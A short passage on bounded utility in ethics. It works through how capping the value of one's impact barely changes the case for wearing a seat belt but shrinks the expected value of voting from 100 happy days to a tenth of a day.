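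A low limit on value hardly changes the case for wearing a seat belt, because a human lifetime is short enough for each day to keep nearly its full value. It has more effect on the case for voting. Suppose the better candidate would give 100 million people ten extra happy days each. For an altruist who counts every day equally, a one in ten million chance of deciding the election is worth 100 happy days. If he limits the value of any difference he makes to a million days, the vote is worth only a tenth of a day, and he might reasonably stay at home.
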